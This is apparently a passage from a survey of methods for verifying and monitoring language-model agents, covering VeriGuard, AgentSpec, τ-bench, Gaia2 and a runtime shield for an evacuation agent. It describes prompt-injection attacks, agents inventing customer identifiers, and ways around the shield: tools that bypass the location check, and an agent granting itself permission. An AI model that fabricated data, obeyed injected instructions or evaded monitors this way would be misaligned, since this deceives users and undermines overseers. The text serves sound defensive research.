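1. The user states a rule in plain language, for example that the agent may send emails only to company addresses.
2. The language model writes a Python function that allows or denies an action, along with formal conditions that the function must meet.
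3. The system looks for ambiguities and asks the user about them. If no user is available, it picks the most plausible interpretation.
4. It generates tests and revises the function until the function passes them.
5. A program verifier called Nagini tries to prove that the function meets its conditions. If the proof fails, the language model gets the error and tries again, up to a fixed number of times.

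The proof takes the form of a Hoare triple, {P} f {Q}, which means that if P is true before the function f runs, Q is true afterwards. For the email rule, it could be

{recipients is a list of addresses} f {if f allows the email, every address ends in "@example.com"}

The proof covers every possible list of recipients.

The function checks each action before the agent carries it out. But the function needs a list of addresses, and the agent's request may be ordinary text, so a language model extracts the list. In an example from the instructions for VeriGuard, the request is for an email to alex@example.com and to a woman called Dona, whose address isn't given, and the extracted list includes "dona@example.com". If Dona works for another company, the function may allow an email that it should have blocked. The proof would still be correct, because it doesn't cover how the list was produced.

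Miculicich and colleagues tested VeriGuard against four kinds of attack, such as malicious instructions hidden in tool output. About half of the attacks on an agent running Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded without a defence, and none succeeded with VeriGuard. A simpler guardrail, which asked a language model whether the agent was breaking the policy, also stopped every attack, but agents completed fewer tasks with it than with VeriGuard.

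| Agent's model | Tasks completed with the guardrail | Tasks completed with VeriGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40.2% | 63.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 51.5% | 67.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 44.6% | 57.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 68.3% | 85.1% |

Much of this difference probably comes from what VeriGuard does after it detects a violation. When it only blocked the action, the Gemini 2.5 Flash agent completed 38.1% of its tasks. The 63.3% result came from a version that stopped the suspicious tool call, showed the agent which policy it had broken, and prompted it for a new plan.

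The proof made no measurable difference to security in these tests. When the researchers added VeriGuard's components one at a time, the attack success rate reached zero before they added the proof. A proof might matter more against an attacker who studies the function for gaps. Even then, as Miculicich and colleagues acknowledge, a person has to check that the conditions express what the user wanted, because a language model wrote them.

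### Rules that run alongside the agent

*AgentSpec* (2025) presents a small language for rules that act while the agent is working. Each rule has a trigger, a condition and an enforcement. A shop's rule for large refunds might look like this:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Trigger | The agent is about to pay a refund |
| Condition | The amount is more than £100 |
| Enforcement | Ask the shop's owner to confirm |

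If the agent tries to pay £80, the trigger occurs but the condition is false, so the payment goes through. A payment of £150 has to wait for the owner's approval. A rule can also stop an action or make the language model re-examine it. Dantas and colleagues report that AgentSpec prevented more than 90% of unsafe actions by agents that run code, and every hazardous action by agents in household-style settings. Each rule took milliseconds to evaluate.

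Fang (2026) argues in *AgentVerify* that AgentSpec's conditions depend only on the current action. If so, a customer who wants £150 could ask for two refunds of £75, and neither would break the rule although together they exceed the limit. Fang's own example is less convincing. He says that AgentSpec can't express the rule that an agent must ask for confirmation before a risky tool call, but the refund rule does this by requiring confirmation when the agent attempts the call.

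Fang's system, AgentVerify, checks rules about whole sequences of actions. It assumes the language model might choose anything and tracks only what the surrounding software can observe, such as tool calls and writes to memory. It has 23 templates for temporal-logic rules. A monitor checks some of them during the run, and a slower program checks all of them against the complete trace afterwards.

In a test with 15 artificial scenarios, the check after the run scored highest, at 86.67%, but it happens too late to prevent any harm. Simple conditions on each separate action scored 80%, a difference of one scenario, which is not statistically significant. The monitor scored only 6.67%, because many violations took more steps than it could track.

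One scenario also shows how easily a rule can be written incorrectly. A user asks the agent to delete a temporary file and email a summary to a manager. When it does, AgentVerify reports a violation of the rule that an email must never follow a deletion. Fang explains that the agent should have asked for human approval between the two steps. But the rule, as listed, doesn't mention approval, so an agent that asked for it would still break the rule.

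Like ProbGuard, *AgentGuard* (2025) estimates how likely a violation is, but it keeps updating its model, a Markov decision process, as the agent works.

### Why blocking unsafe actions may not produce safe tasks

The safe success rate measures whether an agent is both safe and useful:

safe success rate = tasks completed correctly with no violation / all tasks

If an agent completes 60 tasks out of 100 and breaks a rule in 25 of those 60, its safe success rate is 35%.

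*The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) measured this rate on τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer-service conversations. It compared three designs on 50 airline tasks and 115 shop tasks.

- In the first, the language model's tool calls went straight through.
- In the second, the same language model also acted as a planner and as a verifier, which could reject a call and give a reason. The agent could then revise the call, with up to three attempts.
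- The third was like the second, but the verifier's instructions also included the airline's or shop's rules.

Every task was run three times with each design and each of two fairly small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, for a total of 2,970 runs. A run counted as unsafe if the agent skipped a required identity check, made an irreversible change without the customer's explicit consent, or used an identifier it had made up.

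The table compares the first design with the third.

| Model and domain | Completed, no verifier | Completed safely, no verifier | Completed, with verifier | Completed safely, with verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 0.0% | 23.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, shop | 21.2% | 0.0% | 21.5% | 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 0.7% | 25.3% | 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, shop | 4.9% | 2.6% | 5.5% | 2.9% |

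The highest safe success rate in the study was 5.3%, which GLM-4-9B achieved on airline tasks with the second design. But in the shop, the verifier blocked 94.1% of the non-compliant tool calls that GPT-OSS-20B proposed.

Dantas and colleagues call this gap the "verifier tax" and summarise the finding as "enforcement reduces" the safe success rate. In the data, however, neither kind of verifier ever lowered that rate, which was already between 0% and 2.6% without one. Sah and colleagues use the term for the extra computation, since the agents used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens with a verifier.

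The rates were low mainly because the models made up identifiers, which happened in 93.7% of GPT-OSS-20B's shop runs. In one conversation, a customer hesitated to share personal details, so the agent looked up "John Doe" with the postcode 12345. The simulated shop accepted this and the agent completed the task. The verifier was unlikely to stop such lookups because it was instructed to approve any tool that searches for a customer, since an agent has to search before it can confirm who someone is. This may explain why almost every run still contained a violation even though the verifier blocked nearly all the violations it was looking for.

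Dantas and colleagues offer a different explanation, that a blocked agent looks for another unsafe route to the same goal. This is plausible, but the study provides little evidence for it. The John Doe conversation came from the design with no verifier, so the agent wasn't reacting to a block. Rejections also reduced task completion less than one might expect. Among runs with a verifier, agents completed 18.7% of tasks with a rejection but no tool error, compared with 21.3% of tasks with neither, though these small models failed most tasks in both cases.

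Blocking single actions may also fall short for more general reasons. Small error rates add up over a run. If a verifier catches 94% of violations and an agent attempts ten, the chance of catching all ten is 54%. Some violations, like the two £75 refunds, consist entirely of permitted actions. And blocking an action doesn't give the agent an alternative, so the customer may be safe but still without help.

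Blocking can work well when the agent has a safe alternative. In one airline run, a customer wanted a full refund for a cheap ticket and said he had booked it ten hours earlier. The booking was more than 24 hours old, so the rules didn't allow a refund. The agent tried to issue the refund anyway, but the verifier rejected the call and gave the reason. The agent then explained the rule and, when the customer insisted, transferred him to a human, which was the correct outcome.

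Kamath and colleagues' system, Agent-C, helps the agent find such an alternative. While the model is generating a tool call, Agent-C blocks any continuation that would break a rule, so the model writes a permitted call instead. According to Dantas and colleagues, this raised GPT-5's compliance from 83.7% to 100% and its task completion rate from 66.1% to 70.6%. If every run complied, every completed task was also safe by those rules, so the safe success rate was about 70%. Sah and colleagues' study used different models and rules, so the results aren't directly comparable, but very low safe success rates don't seem to be inevitable.

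To catch made-up identifiers, Sah and colleagues propose a simple program that rejects any identifier missing from the results of earlier tool calls. To allow the first lookup, the program would also have to accept details that the customer has given. It would then block the John Doe lookup, but not a lookup for a customer who gives someone else's name. None of the systems that Dantas and colleagues reviewed includes such a check.

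### How strong is the evidence?

Dantas and colleagues searched for newer work up to 30 August 2026 and found no replication of the verifier-tax figures. They cite two other benchmarks with a similar pattern. On one, which covers web, phone and robot agents, the best agent completed fewer than 40% of tasks while obeying all the safety rules, even though nothing blocked its actions. On the other, an agent designed for safety did much better than ordinary agents, which suggests that the gap depends on the agent's design.

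The survey also rates the field's nine main claims with GRADE, a scale from medicine that runs from "high" to "very low". Seven claims were rated "very low", meaning the true figure is likely to differ substantially from the reported one. Each rests on one or two studies in narrow domains. They include the PDDL translation rates, the 100% compliance under runtime enforcement, and the verifier tax. The two claims rated "moderate" are that language models write grammatical temporal logic more than 90% of the time and that none of 16 agents scored above 60% on a large safety benchmark from 2024, though today's agents may well score higher.

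These grades are fairly generous. Dantas and colleagues start each claim at "high" and mark it down for weaknesses, whereas medical reviewers start observational studies at "low". With the stricter starting point, the two moderate claims would drop to "low".

The survey may have missed some supporting evidence. One person did the original screening. When three of the authors repeated the search in September 2026, they agreed on 11 relevant studies that the survey had left out. Ten of these were already available at the time of the first search. Several of the 11 describe guards or monitors for agents, so the claims about enforcement may have more support than their grades indicate.

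## How are simulated worlds built for language-model agents?

A customer-service agent works entirely through text and tool calls, so its test world can be much simpler than a driving simulator, which has to reproduce roads, weather and the physics of a turning car. Sah and colleagues measured the verifier tax in a simulated shop that consists of a database, functions that read and change it, and a language model that plays the customer.

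A simulated world has up to four parts. Its state might be a table of orders or a calendar, which the agent reads and changes through its tools. Simulated users or other actors talk to the agent. Events, such as an incoming email, may happen while the agent works. A checker then determines whether the agent succeeded, using either the final state or the whole trace.

### A shop, a customer and a written policy

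*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) simulates a shop with 500 customers and 1,000 orders, and an airline with 300 flights and 2,000 reservations. Each of the agent's tools is a Python function that always has the same effect on the same database. The agent also receives a written policy. The tools enforce some of its rules, for example by rejecting a payment method that isn't in the customer's profile. The agent has to apply the other rules itself. For example, the airline's policy sets how many free bags each passenger gets, but the booking tool accepts whatever number of paid bags the agent enters.

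The model playing the customer has instructions the agent can't see, and it sees the conversation but not the agent's tool calls. In one task it plays Mei Davis, who wants to return a water bottle and exchange two other items for cheaper versions. The policy doesn't allow both for the same order. If she has to choose, she wants to hear how much each option saves and take the one that saves more. The instructions are this detailed because the checker needs exactly one correct outcome. Yao and colleagues ran each shop task more than 40 times and checked the ones agents rarely completed for ambiguities.

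The checker passes the agent only if the final database is identical to the correct one and the agent's messages contain the required information. For Mei Davis, the only change to the database must be the return of the bottle, and the agent must have mentioned 54.04 and 41.64. The agent can look up anything and hold the conversation in any order.

This checker is fast and allows many acceptable traces, but it ignores most of what the agent does along the way. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that an agent could break the policy by returning the bottle without asking Mei Davis to confirm, and still pass. Sah and colleagues had to add their own checks to find such violations.

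OpenRouter's *τ²-Bench*, a leaderboard from a company that gives developers access to many AI models, describes other weaknesses. In some tasks the customer asks for something the policy forbids, so the database should end up unchanged. An agent that refused every request would pass these tasks. The check on messages can also be too strict. In one task the agent must report a saving of $23,553, and it fails if it writes "$23,552.50", because the checker searches for the exact digits.

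### Measuring consistency with pass^k

A shop needs an agent that handles a request correctly every time, so Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k, the chance that k separate runs of the same task all succeed, averaged over the tasks. If a task has n runs and c of them succeed, the estimate for that task is

C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. Suppose an agent succeeds in 6 of 8 runs. Of the 28 possible pairs of runs, 15 contain only successes, so pass^2 is 54%. Of the 70 possible groups of four, 15 contain only successes, so pass^4 is 21%. A more common measure, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds. For this agent, pass@4 is 100%, since only two runs failed.

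In 2024, GPT-4o completed about 61% of the shop's tasks in a single run, but its pass^8, the average chance of completing the same task in all eight of eight runs, was only about 25%. If every task had been equally difficult, pass^8 would have been 0.61⁸, or about 2%. The agent must therefore have been quite reliable on some tasks and unreliable on others, which an average success rate doesn't show.

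Runs of the same task differ only in the words the two language models produce. The customer's identity, her wishes and the database stay the same. A high pass^8 therefore shows that an agent can handle eight versions of one conversation, but not that it can handle eight different customers.

### Later versions and current scores

In the original *τ-bench*, only the agent can change the database. *τ²-Bench* (2025) adds a telephone company whose customers have tools too. The agent can look up an account, but only the customer can switch off airplane mode on her phone, so the agent has to persuade her to do it and explain how. Giving the customer tools also makes her more predictable, since code determines what her actions do.

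Sierra's *τ³-Bench* adds a simulated bank with 698 internal documents. The agent has to find the relevant policy in them and sometimes discover which tools exist. The release also includes simulated phone calls with accents, background noise and bad connections. Sierra's *τ-voice* explains that a separate language model decides every two seconds whether the caller interrupts, gives way or makes a sound to show they are listening.

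| World | Earlier score | Latest top score |
|---|---|---|
| Airline, in text | About 35% (GPT-4o, 2024) | 80.0% (GPT-5.1, November 2026) |
| Bank, in text | About 25% (GPT-5.2, at release) | 51.3% (Qwen3.8 Max, December 2026) |
| Phone calls | 30% (August 2025) | 67% (April 2026) |

The latest airline score comes from OpenRouter, and the latest bank score from Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark*. The two airline scores aren't strictly comparable, because the later tests use a different model to play the customer. According to Barres, one of the benchmark's developers, the bank test was released on 18 March 2026, so its top score doubled in about nine months. At release, giving the model exactly the documents it needed raised its score only to 40%, so finding the right policy was only part of the difficulty.

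The airline scores are harder to interpret. Of the 141 entries on OpenRouter's list, 84 score between 70% and 80%. OpenRouter notes that the best models still fail one task in five, and the narrow range of scores suggests that some of the remaining failures come from the test. Princeton HAL's leaderboard, *τ-bench (airline, original)*, reports known faults in 24 of the original 50 airline tasks, including wrong answers in the key and contradictions in the policy. Sierra has since corrected many of the older tasks.

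### A world that doesn't wait

In τ-bench, nothing happens while the agent is thinking. Dennis and colleagues made the same simplification when they assumed that a satellite's program reasons instantaneously. Even a long simulation may work this way. *ARE* (2025) gives the example of VendingBench, in which an agent runs a vending-machine business. Time advances only when the agent acts, and the agent learns what customers bought each simulated morning.

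*Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) simulates a smartphone on which time passes while the language model is generating text. The phone has twelve apps and 101 tools, and contains an invented person's emails, contacts and appointments. Each scenario includes a schedule of events, which may happen at a fixed time or a set time after another event. The phone notifies the agent of some events, but the agent must look for the others itself.

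In one task, the agent has to message several colleagues to ask who is ordering a cab, and order one itself if nobody replies within three minutes. An agent that thinks for too long may miss the moment to order. This effect is clear in the scores for OpenAI's GPT-5.

| Reasoning effort | Long sequences of actions | Timed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 31.9% | 5.2% |
| Low | 52.7% | 2.3% |
| High | 69.2% | 0.0% |

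More reasoning made the model much better at long sequences of actions but worse at meeting deadlines. When Froger and colleagues stopped counting thinking time, the high-effort version's score on timed tasks rose from 0.0% to 34.4%. It had therefore failed about a third of these tasks only because it was slow, while the rest were too hard for it even without the delay. Timed scores depend on the hardware running the model as well as the model itself, so faster hardware could raise them.

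The Gaia2 checker examines the trace as well as the outcome. The agent may read freely, but every action that changes something must match a list written by a person. Identifiers must match exactly, while a language model judges free text such as the wording of an email. The actions must also follow any required order and fall within set time windows. On 450 runs labelled by people, the checker agreed with the labels 98% of the time. A language model judging the runs on its own agreed 72% of the time, and nearly half of the runs it accepted were failures.

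There are no good current scores for the whole benchmark. Meta's *Gaia2 Leaderboard* still has GPT-5 at the top with 42.1%, but all its entries date from September 2025. *OmnilingualGAIA2* (August 2026), which translates part of the benchmark, reported that the tasks furthest from being solved were still the timed ones, those with random tool failures and those requiring several agents to cooperate.

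Each Gaia2 scenario normally starts with a fresh copy of the phone. In *No Reset* (2026), the phone stays as the previous task left it. This is more realistic but makes scenarios harder to write, because one task may delete an appointment that a later task depends on. *No Reset* used a program to find such conflicts in the lists of expected actions, and an AI reviewer to look for those the lists didn't show.

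### Coded tools and imitated tools

A coded tool gives repeatable results, and the checker can read the state directly. The main risk is human error, as in the faulty airline tasks. A coded tool also takes a lot of work to build and covers only the situations its programmer thought of. In *Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training*, Li, Inan and colleagues (2025) call coded worlds heavy and brittle, and have a language model imitate the tools instead. The model reads the tool's description and the history of the run, then writes a plausible result, so it needs neither a real database nor access to a real service.

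Using a model to imitate tools makes it easy to simulate a wide range of them. *CM2* (2026) calls this the dominant approach to training tool-using agents, and mentions a small model that imitates more than 20,000 tools. It also describes ToolEmu, which uses imitated tools to find risky behaviour. For example, an engineer can see whether an agent would delete the wrong files without risking real files.

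A tool imitated by a language model may give inconsistent results, because no database keeps them consistent. Suppose an agent cancels an order and the imitated shop later reports that the parcel is on its way. If the agent cancels again, the tester can't tell whether the error came from the agent or the shop. The tool might also accept a call that the real one would reject, which would produce a false alarm or hide a failure. Using another language model to judge the run may not help, because it may accept the same errors. *EnvSimBench* (2026) calls this circular validation and compares the imitated results with results that ordinary programs have verified.

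In *MCP-Persona* (2026), a language model writes the simulator instead of acting as one. The researchers record successful and failed calls to a real tool, and the model writes a Python program that reproduces the tool's behaviour, including its error messages. The program's results are repeatable and an engineer can read its code, but there is little reason to trust it for kinds of call missing from the recordings.

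Coded tools seem clearly better for checking a formal specification, because a rule such as "no data access before authentication" is only useful if the trace reliably records whether the customer was authenticated. Imitated tools are better for a first, broad search for dangerous behaviour, which engineers can then try to reproduce in a coded world.

Even a coded world usually needs a language model to play the customer, since nobody can write replies for every possible conversation. OpenRouter reports that its simulated customer sometimes ends the conversation too early, reveals its hidden instructions, or keeps a stuck agent talking until the run reaches its limit of 200 steps. Each of these errors can make a good agent fail. OpenRouter always has the same model play the customer because changing that model shifts every agent's score.

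A simulated customer may also behave unlike a real one. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) measures differences between the two on τ-bench's 165 tasks, and *Lost in Simulation* (2026) concludes that simulated users are unreliable substitutes for people. This is another form of the reality gap in driving simulators, and a more accurate database would not reduce it.

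### An evacuation agent and its rules

The checkers in τ-bench and Gaia2 only grade an agent. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues, 2026) uses a simulated world to test a shield, a runtime monitor that also blocks actions that would break the specification. The agent organises medical evacuations for an army by reading requests, choosing landing zones, asking for permission to launch and sending casualties' records to hospitals. No army is known to use this agent, which Kekatos and colleagues designed to represent a role that such agents might soon have.

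The rules concern place, order and content. An aircraft with the protective medical marking may not carry anything outside its medical function. Casualty records may go only to approved facilities, and only with authority for that casualty. Urgent casualties must leave within an hour.

Kekatos and colleagues describe a violation made up of four permitted steps.

1. The agent obtains the protective marking for an aircraft.
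2. It plans a route across the front line, which is lawful for a medical flight.
3. It changes the cargo list. The official field still says "cargo", but the free text mentions ammunition.
4. The aircraft crosses the line.

To stop the fourth step, the shield needs the aircraft's location, a record that it has the marking, and the contents of the free text. A rule that checks each call separately can't do this, just as it can't detect a customer splitting a large refund into two small ones.

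### One stream of events and three monitors

All three monitors read the same stream of events. Each event records the time, who acted, the kind of event, the tool, its inputs and any labels. Software between the agent and its tools writes the stream, so an agent influenced by an attacker can't falsify it. One tool call may make several facts true, such as a channel opening and a record gaining a new location. The software gives these facts the same time. If it listed them one after another, a monitor that advances one step per fact would measure time limits incorrectly.

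The place monitor uses a single graph for both terrain and computer networks. Links between points on the ground are measured in kilometres, while a link between two computers has length 0 if both belong to the same group for sharing records and 1 if it crosses into another group. The monitor checks for permitted paths instead of measuring straight-line distance. With a safety distance of 4 km, it rejects a landing zone 3 km from a threat but accepts one only 2.5 km away because hills shield it. It also flags a violation when a newly opened channel gives a casualty record a path to a forbidden network, even if the record hasn't moved.

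This rule would be awkward to write as a temporal-logic formula. In the logic that Kekatos and colleagues use for order, a formula can describe a path of a fixed length, such as two links or ten, but no single formula can cover paths of every length. For a small network of known size, an engineer could write a formula that covers every possible path. The researchers therefore present the separate monitor as a practical choice and don't claim that three monitors are always necessary.

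The order monitor checks what has already happened. One of its rules is

□ (urgent launch → P casualty report)

where P means "at some moment in the past 60 minutes". It can decide such a rule immediately, because nothing that happens later can change the past. For the same reason, the framework can't express the rule that every casualty must eventually reach a surgeon, so an agent that never launched an aircraft would break no rules.

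The deadline rule shows how a reasonable requirement can have strange results when written as a formula. If the report is 61 minutes old, the shield refuses the launch, even though a late flight would presumably be better for the casualty than none. A monitor that only recorded the delay could use this rule safely, but a shield needs a different one.

The content monitor reads text to identify which records contain personal details. It runs first because the other monitors need this information. It also looks for supposedly anonymous summaries that still identify a casualty. The version in the experiments only searches for words on a fixed list, so it can miss paraphrases. Kekatos and colleagues use it as a stand-in for a better classifier.

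### Four verdicts and a trial run

Each monitor returns one of four verdicts: satisfied, presumably satisfied, presumably violated or violated. The two "presumably" verdicts mean that the evidence came from a fallible method, such as the word search. The shield acts on the worst verdict from the three monitors. By default it blocks definite violations and refers presumed ones to a person, but under the strict policy it blocks both.

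Some rules apply only in certain places. Crossing the front line is legal, so the place monitor shouldn't report it as a violation. But the crossing activates the rule about cargo on marked aircraft, which the order and content monitors then check. When the shield blocks an action, it reports which monitors detected the violation and which condition activated the rule.

The shield tries each action on a copy of the simulated world before allowing it in the main simulation. Suppose the agent asks to open a channel to a partner's network. The channel opens in the copy, and the place monitor finds that a casualty record could reach a forbidden computer. The shield refuses the request and discards the change, so the channel never opens in the main simulation.

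In these experiments the copy is exact because the world is a program. For a real evacuation, the copy would be a model of aircraft, networks and terrain, and it could mispredict an action's effects. The shield would then depend on the kind of assumption that Krentsel and colleagues think nobody can fully verify.

### Nine violations and 400 variations

Kekatos and colleagues wrote nine violations and nine legitimate runs for the evacuation agent.

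| Monitors | Violations stopped |
|---|---|
| Place only | 2 of 9 |
| Order only | 2 of 9 |
| Content only | 2 of 9 |
| Place and order | 4 of 9 |
| Order and content | 5 of 9 |
| Place and content | 6 of 9 |
| All three, default policy | 8 of 9 |
| All three, strict policy | 9 of 9 |

No single monitor stopped more than 22% of the violations, but all three together stopped every one under the strict policy. None of these combinations blocked a legitimate run. Under the default policy, the shield referred the remaining violation to a person.

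The low scores for single monitors are partly due to missing information. Without the content monitor, the place monitor lacks the information about which records to protect. When the researchers supplied it, the place monitor caught four violations instead of two. Even with that information, the place and order monitors together missed three. Labels supplied in advance can't cover a summary that the agent writes later.

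The researchers also tested a simpler rule, modelled on AgentSpec, that refuses certain actions on protected records without considering earlier events. It stopped three violations but also blocked three of the nine legitimate runs. This supports keeping track of earlier events, but the researchers built the simpler rule themselves and didn't compare their shield with another system that remembers past actions.

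They repeated the test with an agent that plans military supply convoys and got identical results. They had designed the nine violations in this test to mirror the first nine, so the result shows that the method transfers easily to a new setting but isn't independent evidence that it works. The sample is also small. Even with all nine violations caught, the Wilson interval for the rate of missed violations extends to 29.9%.

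They therefore generated 400 traces for each of the two settings by varying features of the hand-written cases, such as distances, open channels, the timing of permissions and the wording of documents. The shield missed no violations and raised no false alarms, while the best pair of monitors missed 27.7% of the violations. The shield's intervals extend to 1.8% for misses and 2.0% for false alarms. These limits apply only to variations on seven patterns that the researchers had already thought of, and an attacker might use a different one.

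### The fault that the hand-written tests hid

At first the generated traces produced false alarms. The agent may open a channel to another organisation if it has authority to share the casualty's record. The shield looked up this authority under the partner's name when the agent sent a record directly, but under the name of the receiving computer's group when the agent opened a channel. If the authority had been granted under the partner's name, the shield did not find it when the agent opened a channel.

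In the hand-written violation, nobody had granted any authority, so both searches correctly found nothing and the shield correctly blocked it. The fault could appear only when someone had granted authority and the agent then opened a channel. The generator produced 33 legitimate runs like this, and the shield blocked all of them. It allowed them after the researchers made both searches use the same name.

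A person writing a test for a rule against unauthorised sharing tends to think of an agent with no authority, but the generator combined permissions and channels without regard to what each test was meant to show. It also created legitimate runs that differed from violations in only one respect, so an overcautious shield would be unlikely to pass. A test set containing only violations would not have exposed overcaution, since a shield that blocks everything would get a perfect score.

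### Can the agent still do its job?

Kekatos and colleagues also ran 400 complete missions in which a scripted planner chose where to send a casualty's record and could try again after a refusal. The planner searched for the fastest option and had no access to the sharing rules.

| | Without the shield | With the shield |
|---|---|---|
| Missions with a violation | 77% | 0% |
| Records delivered | 100% | 85% |

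In this experiment, the shield raised the share of missions that delivered the record without breaking a rule from 23% to 85%. It blocked at least one action in 308 missions. The planner recovered in 248 of these, usually with two extra tool calls, and gave up in the other 60. Failing was the correct outcome in those missions because no permitted facility was within reach.

This is a much better result than Sah and colleagues found with small language models, but the researchers had programmed the planner to respond correctly to each kind of refusal, whereas a language model has to work out the right response itself. If the place monitor refused an action, the planner tried the next facility, and if the order monitor refused one, it requested the missing permission.

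The only language model tested was Llama 3.2 3B, which is small enough to run on a laptop. With a malicious instruction planted in its input, the model reached a forbidden state in 6 of 12 episodes without the shield and in none of 12 with it. Without the planted instruction, the figures were 1 of 12 and 0 of 12, a difference that could easily be chance. The shield refused more calls in the harmless episodes (4.6 on average) than in those with the planted instruction (2.4). With 12 episodes per condition, the experiment shows that the shield can intercept a real model's actions, but it gives little evidence of how often a stronger model would get past the shield or how much useful work the shield would prevent.

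### Ways around the shield

The guarantee covers only actions that pass through the monitors. When Kekatos and colleagues looked for ways around them, they found three tools that could put a record on a forbidden network without triggering the place check. One created records, one copied them and one wrote summaries. The shield blocked an agent that opened a forbidden channel for an existing record, but the agent could open the channel first and create the record afterwards. The rule was correct, but the researchers hadn't connected it to every tool that could break it. They now try to place a record somewhere forbidden with each such tool and check that the shield refuses.

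The agent could also use the tool that grants permission to share records, so it could authorise itself, and the order monitor would accept that permission. The event stream already recorded who performed each action, but the monitor didn't use that information. The monitor now ignores any permission the agent grants itself.

MonPoly, an independent monitoring program, had reported the same violations as the order monitor in the hand-written runs. That comparison couldn't have revealed either problem, because it tested only whether the monitor applied its rules correctly to the events it received. Kekatos and colleagues found both problems after finishing the rest of the evaluation. They repaired the shield and repeated all the experiments, but they don't claim to have found every such gap.

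## What must an agent be like for these tests to work?

Kekatos and colleagues could stop their evacuation agent from authorising itself because the event stream recorded who had granted each permission. Without that record, a better rule would not have helped. Every way of checking an agent depends on features like this record, and some agents lack so many of them that more testing helps little.

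| Requirement | Checks that need it | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| A decision component separate from low-level control | Model checking of decisions | The checker must also model motors and sensors, and the search becomes too large |
| A language with a formal meaning | Model checking and proof | Nobody can work out for certain what the program may do next |
| A finite or bounded state | Model checking, with or without probabilities | The search may never end |
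| A policy that testers can query and restart from a chosen state | Building a Markov chain from a neural network; searches that return to a promising moment | Testers can only watch whole runs and seldom see rare situations |
| Randomness that testers can fix or measure | Replaying failures; estimating failure rates | A failure may vanish on the next run, and a pass may be luck |
| A complete record of actions and who took them | Runtime monitors, shields and other checks of traces | The agent can break a rule unseen or grant itself permission |
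| The same behaviour in tests and in use | Every test of a learned agent | The results don't apply once the test is over |

Hand-programmed agents with beliefs, goals and plans can meet the first three requirements by design. A neural-network policy usually does not meet the first two, but a tester can give the network any observation and read off its action. Language-model agents are unusually easy to restart, because their memory of a run is mostly text that a tester can save, edit and reuse. The tester also has to restore the environment, which is possible with a simulated shop but not with the internet.

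The simulator at GoMentum was deterministic, yet repeated runs with identical settings differed. Testers therefore need to measure variation even when they think they have removed it.

A formal language lets people find surprises in a program but doesn't prevent them. *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (Dennis and Fisher, 2024) describes a smart home that reasons with an explicit ethical theory, the principle of double effect, which requires among other things that a bad consequence never be the means to a good one. The designers gave "people are safe" a value of 10 and "lights are on" a value of −1, because lighting uses electricity. When a fire broke out in the dark, people needed the lights to see their way out. The home ruled out the evacuation because turning on the lights counted as a bad means to a good end.

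Each line of that program looks reasonable, and Dennis and Fisher think many people would have approved it. A model checker can find the fault by checking whether the home always evacuates when there is a fire, day or night, but only because the program's rules have exact meanings. If a neural network had the same kind of fault, there would be no line of code to show it, and testers would find it only if it occurred during a run.

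### An agent designed for checking

The limited instruction set agent (LISA) was designed to make checking easier. In *Reducing complexity of autonomous control agents for verifiability*, Izzo, Qu and Veres (2016) derived it from Jason, the language Chance and colleagues used to program their simulated pedestrians.

In every reasoning cycle, a Jason agent selects one event to respond to, one of the plans that suit the event, and one of its current intentions to act on. Jason doesn't fully specify how to make these selections. Unless the method is known, a checker has to treat each one as an open choice, so the natural model is a Markov decision process. For example, if three events are waiting, each has two suitable plans, and the agent then has five intentions to choose from, a single cycle can continue in 30 ways.

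LISA removes the selections. It responds to every new event at once and starts every plan whose trigger has occurred and whose guard is true, and the plans run side by side. It also simplifies the agent's memory:

- Goals and beliefs are the same kind of entry.
- Every action reports whether it succeeded, partly succeeded or failed, and the report becomes a belief.
- The agent applies its logical rules in each cycle until they lead to no new conclusions.

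The current set of beliefs then determines what the agent does next. The only uncertainty is which observations and reports will arrive, and the programmer supplies their probabilities. An engineer can therefore model the agent as a Markov chain, for which PRISM computes a single probability instead of a range.

Izzo and colleagues prove this in outline under two different assumptions. Their first theorem requires the observations and reports to be independent. If a gripper fails one time in ten and its failures are independent, the probability of three in a row is 1 in 1,000. But if a jammed motor caused the first failure, the next two are almost certain. The second theorem allows the environment and the human operator to be Markov chains themselves, so "motor jammed" can be a state that persists, but only if the engineer thinks to include it.

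Removing the open choices doesn't reduce the number of states, so a full check before use may still be too complex. Izzo and colleagues therefore also propose running PRISM during the mission. In their example, a boat has to explore two areas, and bad weather doubles its fuel use. At each decision, PRISM computes the probability of completing the mission from the state each plan would lead to, and the boat takes the plan with the higher probability.

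### What the restrictions cost

An agent simple enough to check may be too simple to be useful. LISA has no built-in way to weigh one plan against another, so if "explore the area" and "return to base" are triggered together, it starts both. The programmer has to write guards that prevent this or let another component settle the conflict. Izzo and colleagues suggest an implementation in which a separate optimiser reconciles competing demands on speed and direction. The Markov chain represents that optimiser only through the probabilities that actions succeed, so the checker can't examine that part of the decision.

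Using PRISM to choose plans restores some of the lost ability, but Izzo and colleagues acknowledge that a more complex way of selecting plans may not fit a Markov chain. The chain remains accurate if the selection depends only on the current beliefs, because each state still leads to one known choice, but not if it depends on something else, such as how much computing time the planner had. Izzo and colleagues offer proofs and a worked example but no experiment, so they don't show how much the restrictions reduce the agent's ability in practice.

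The limits apply only to the component that makes the high-level decisions. Perception and steering can be as sophisticated as the engineer likes. *Verifying autonomous systems* points out that the high-level program rarely uses exact sensor values. Some of LISA's changes even make the agent more capable than a Jason agent, which can handle only one event per cycle.

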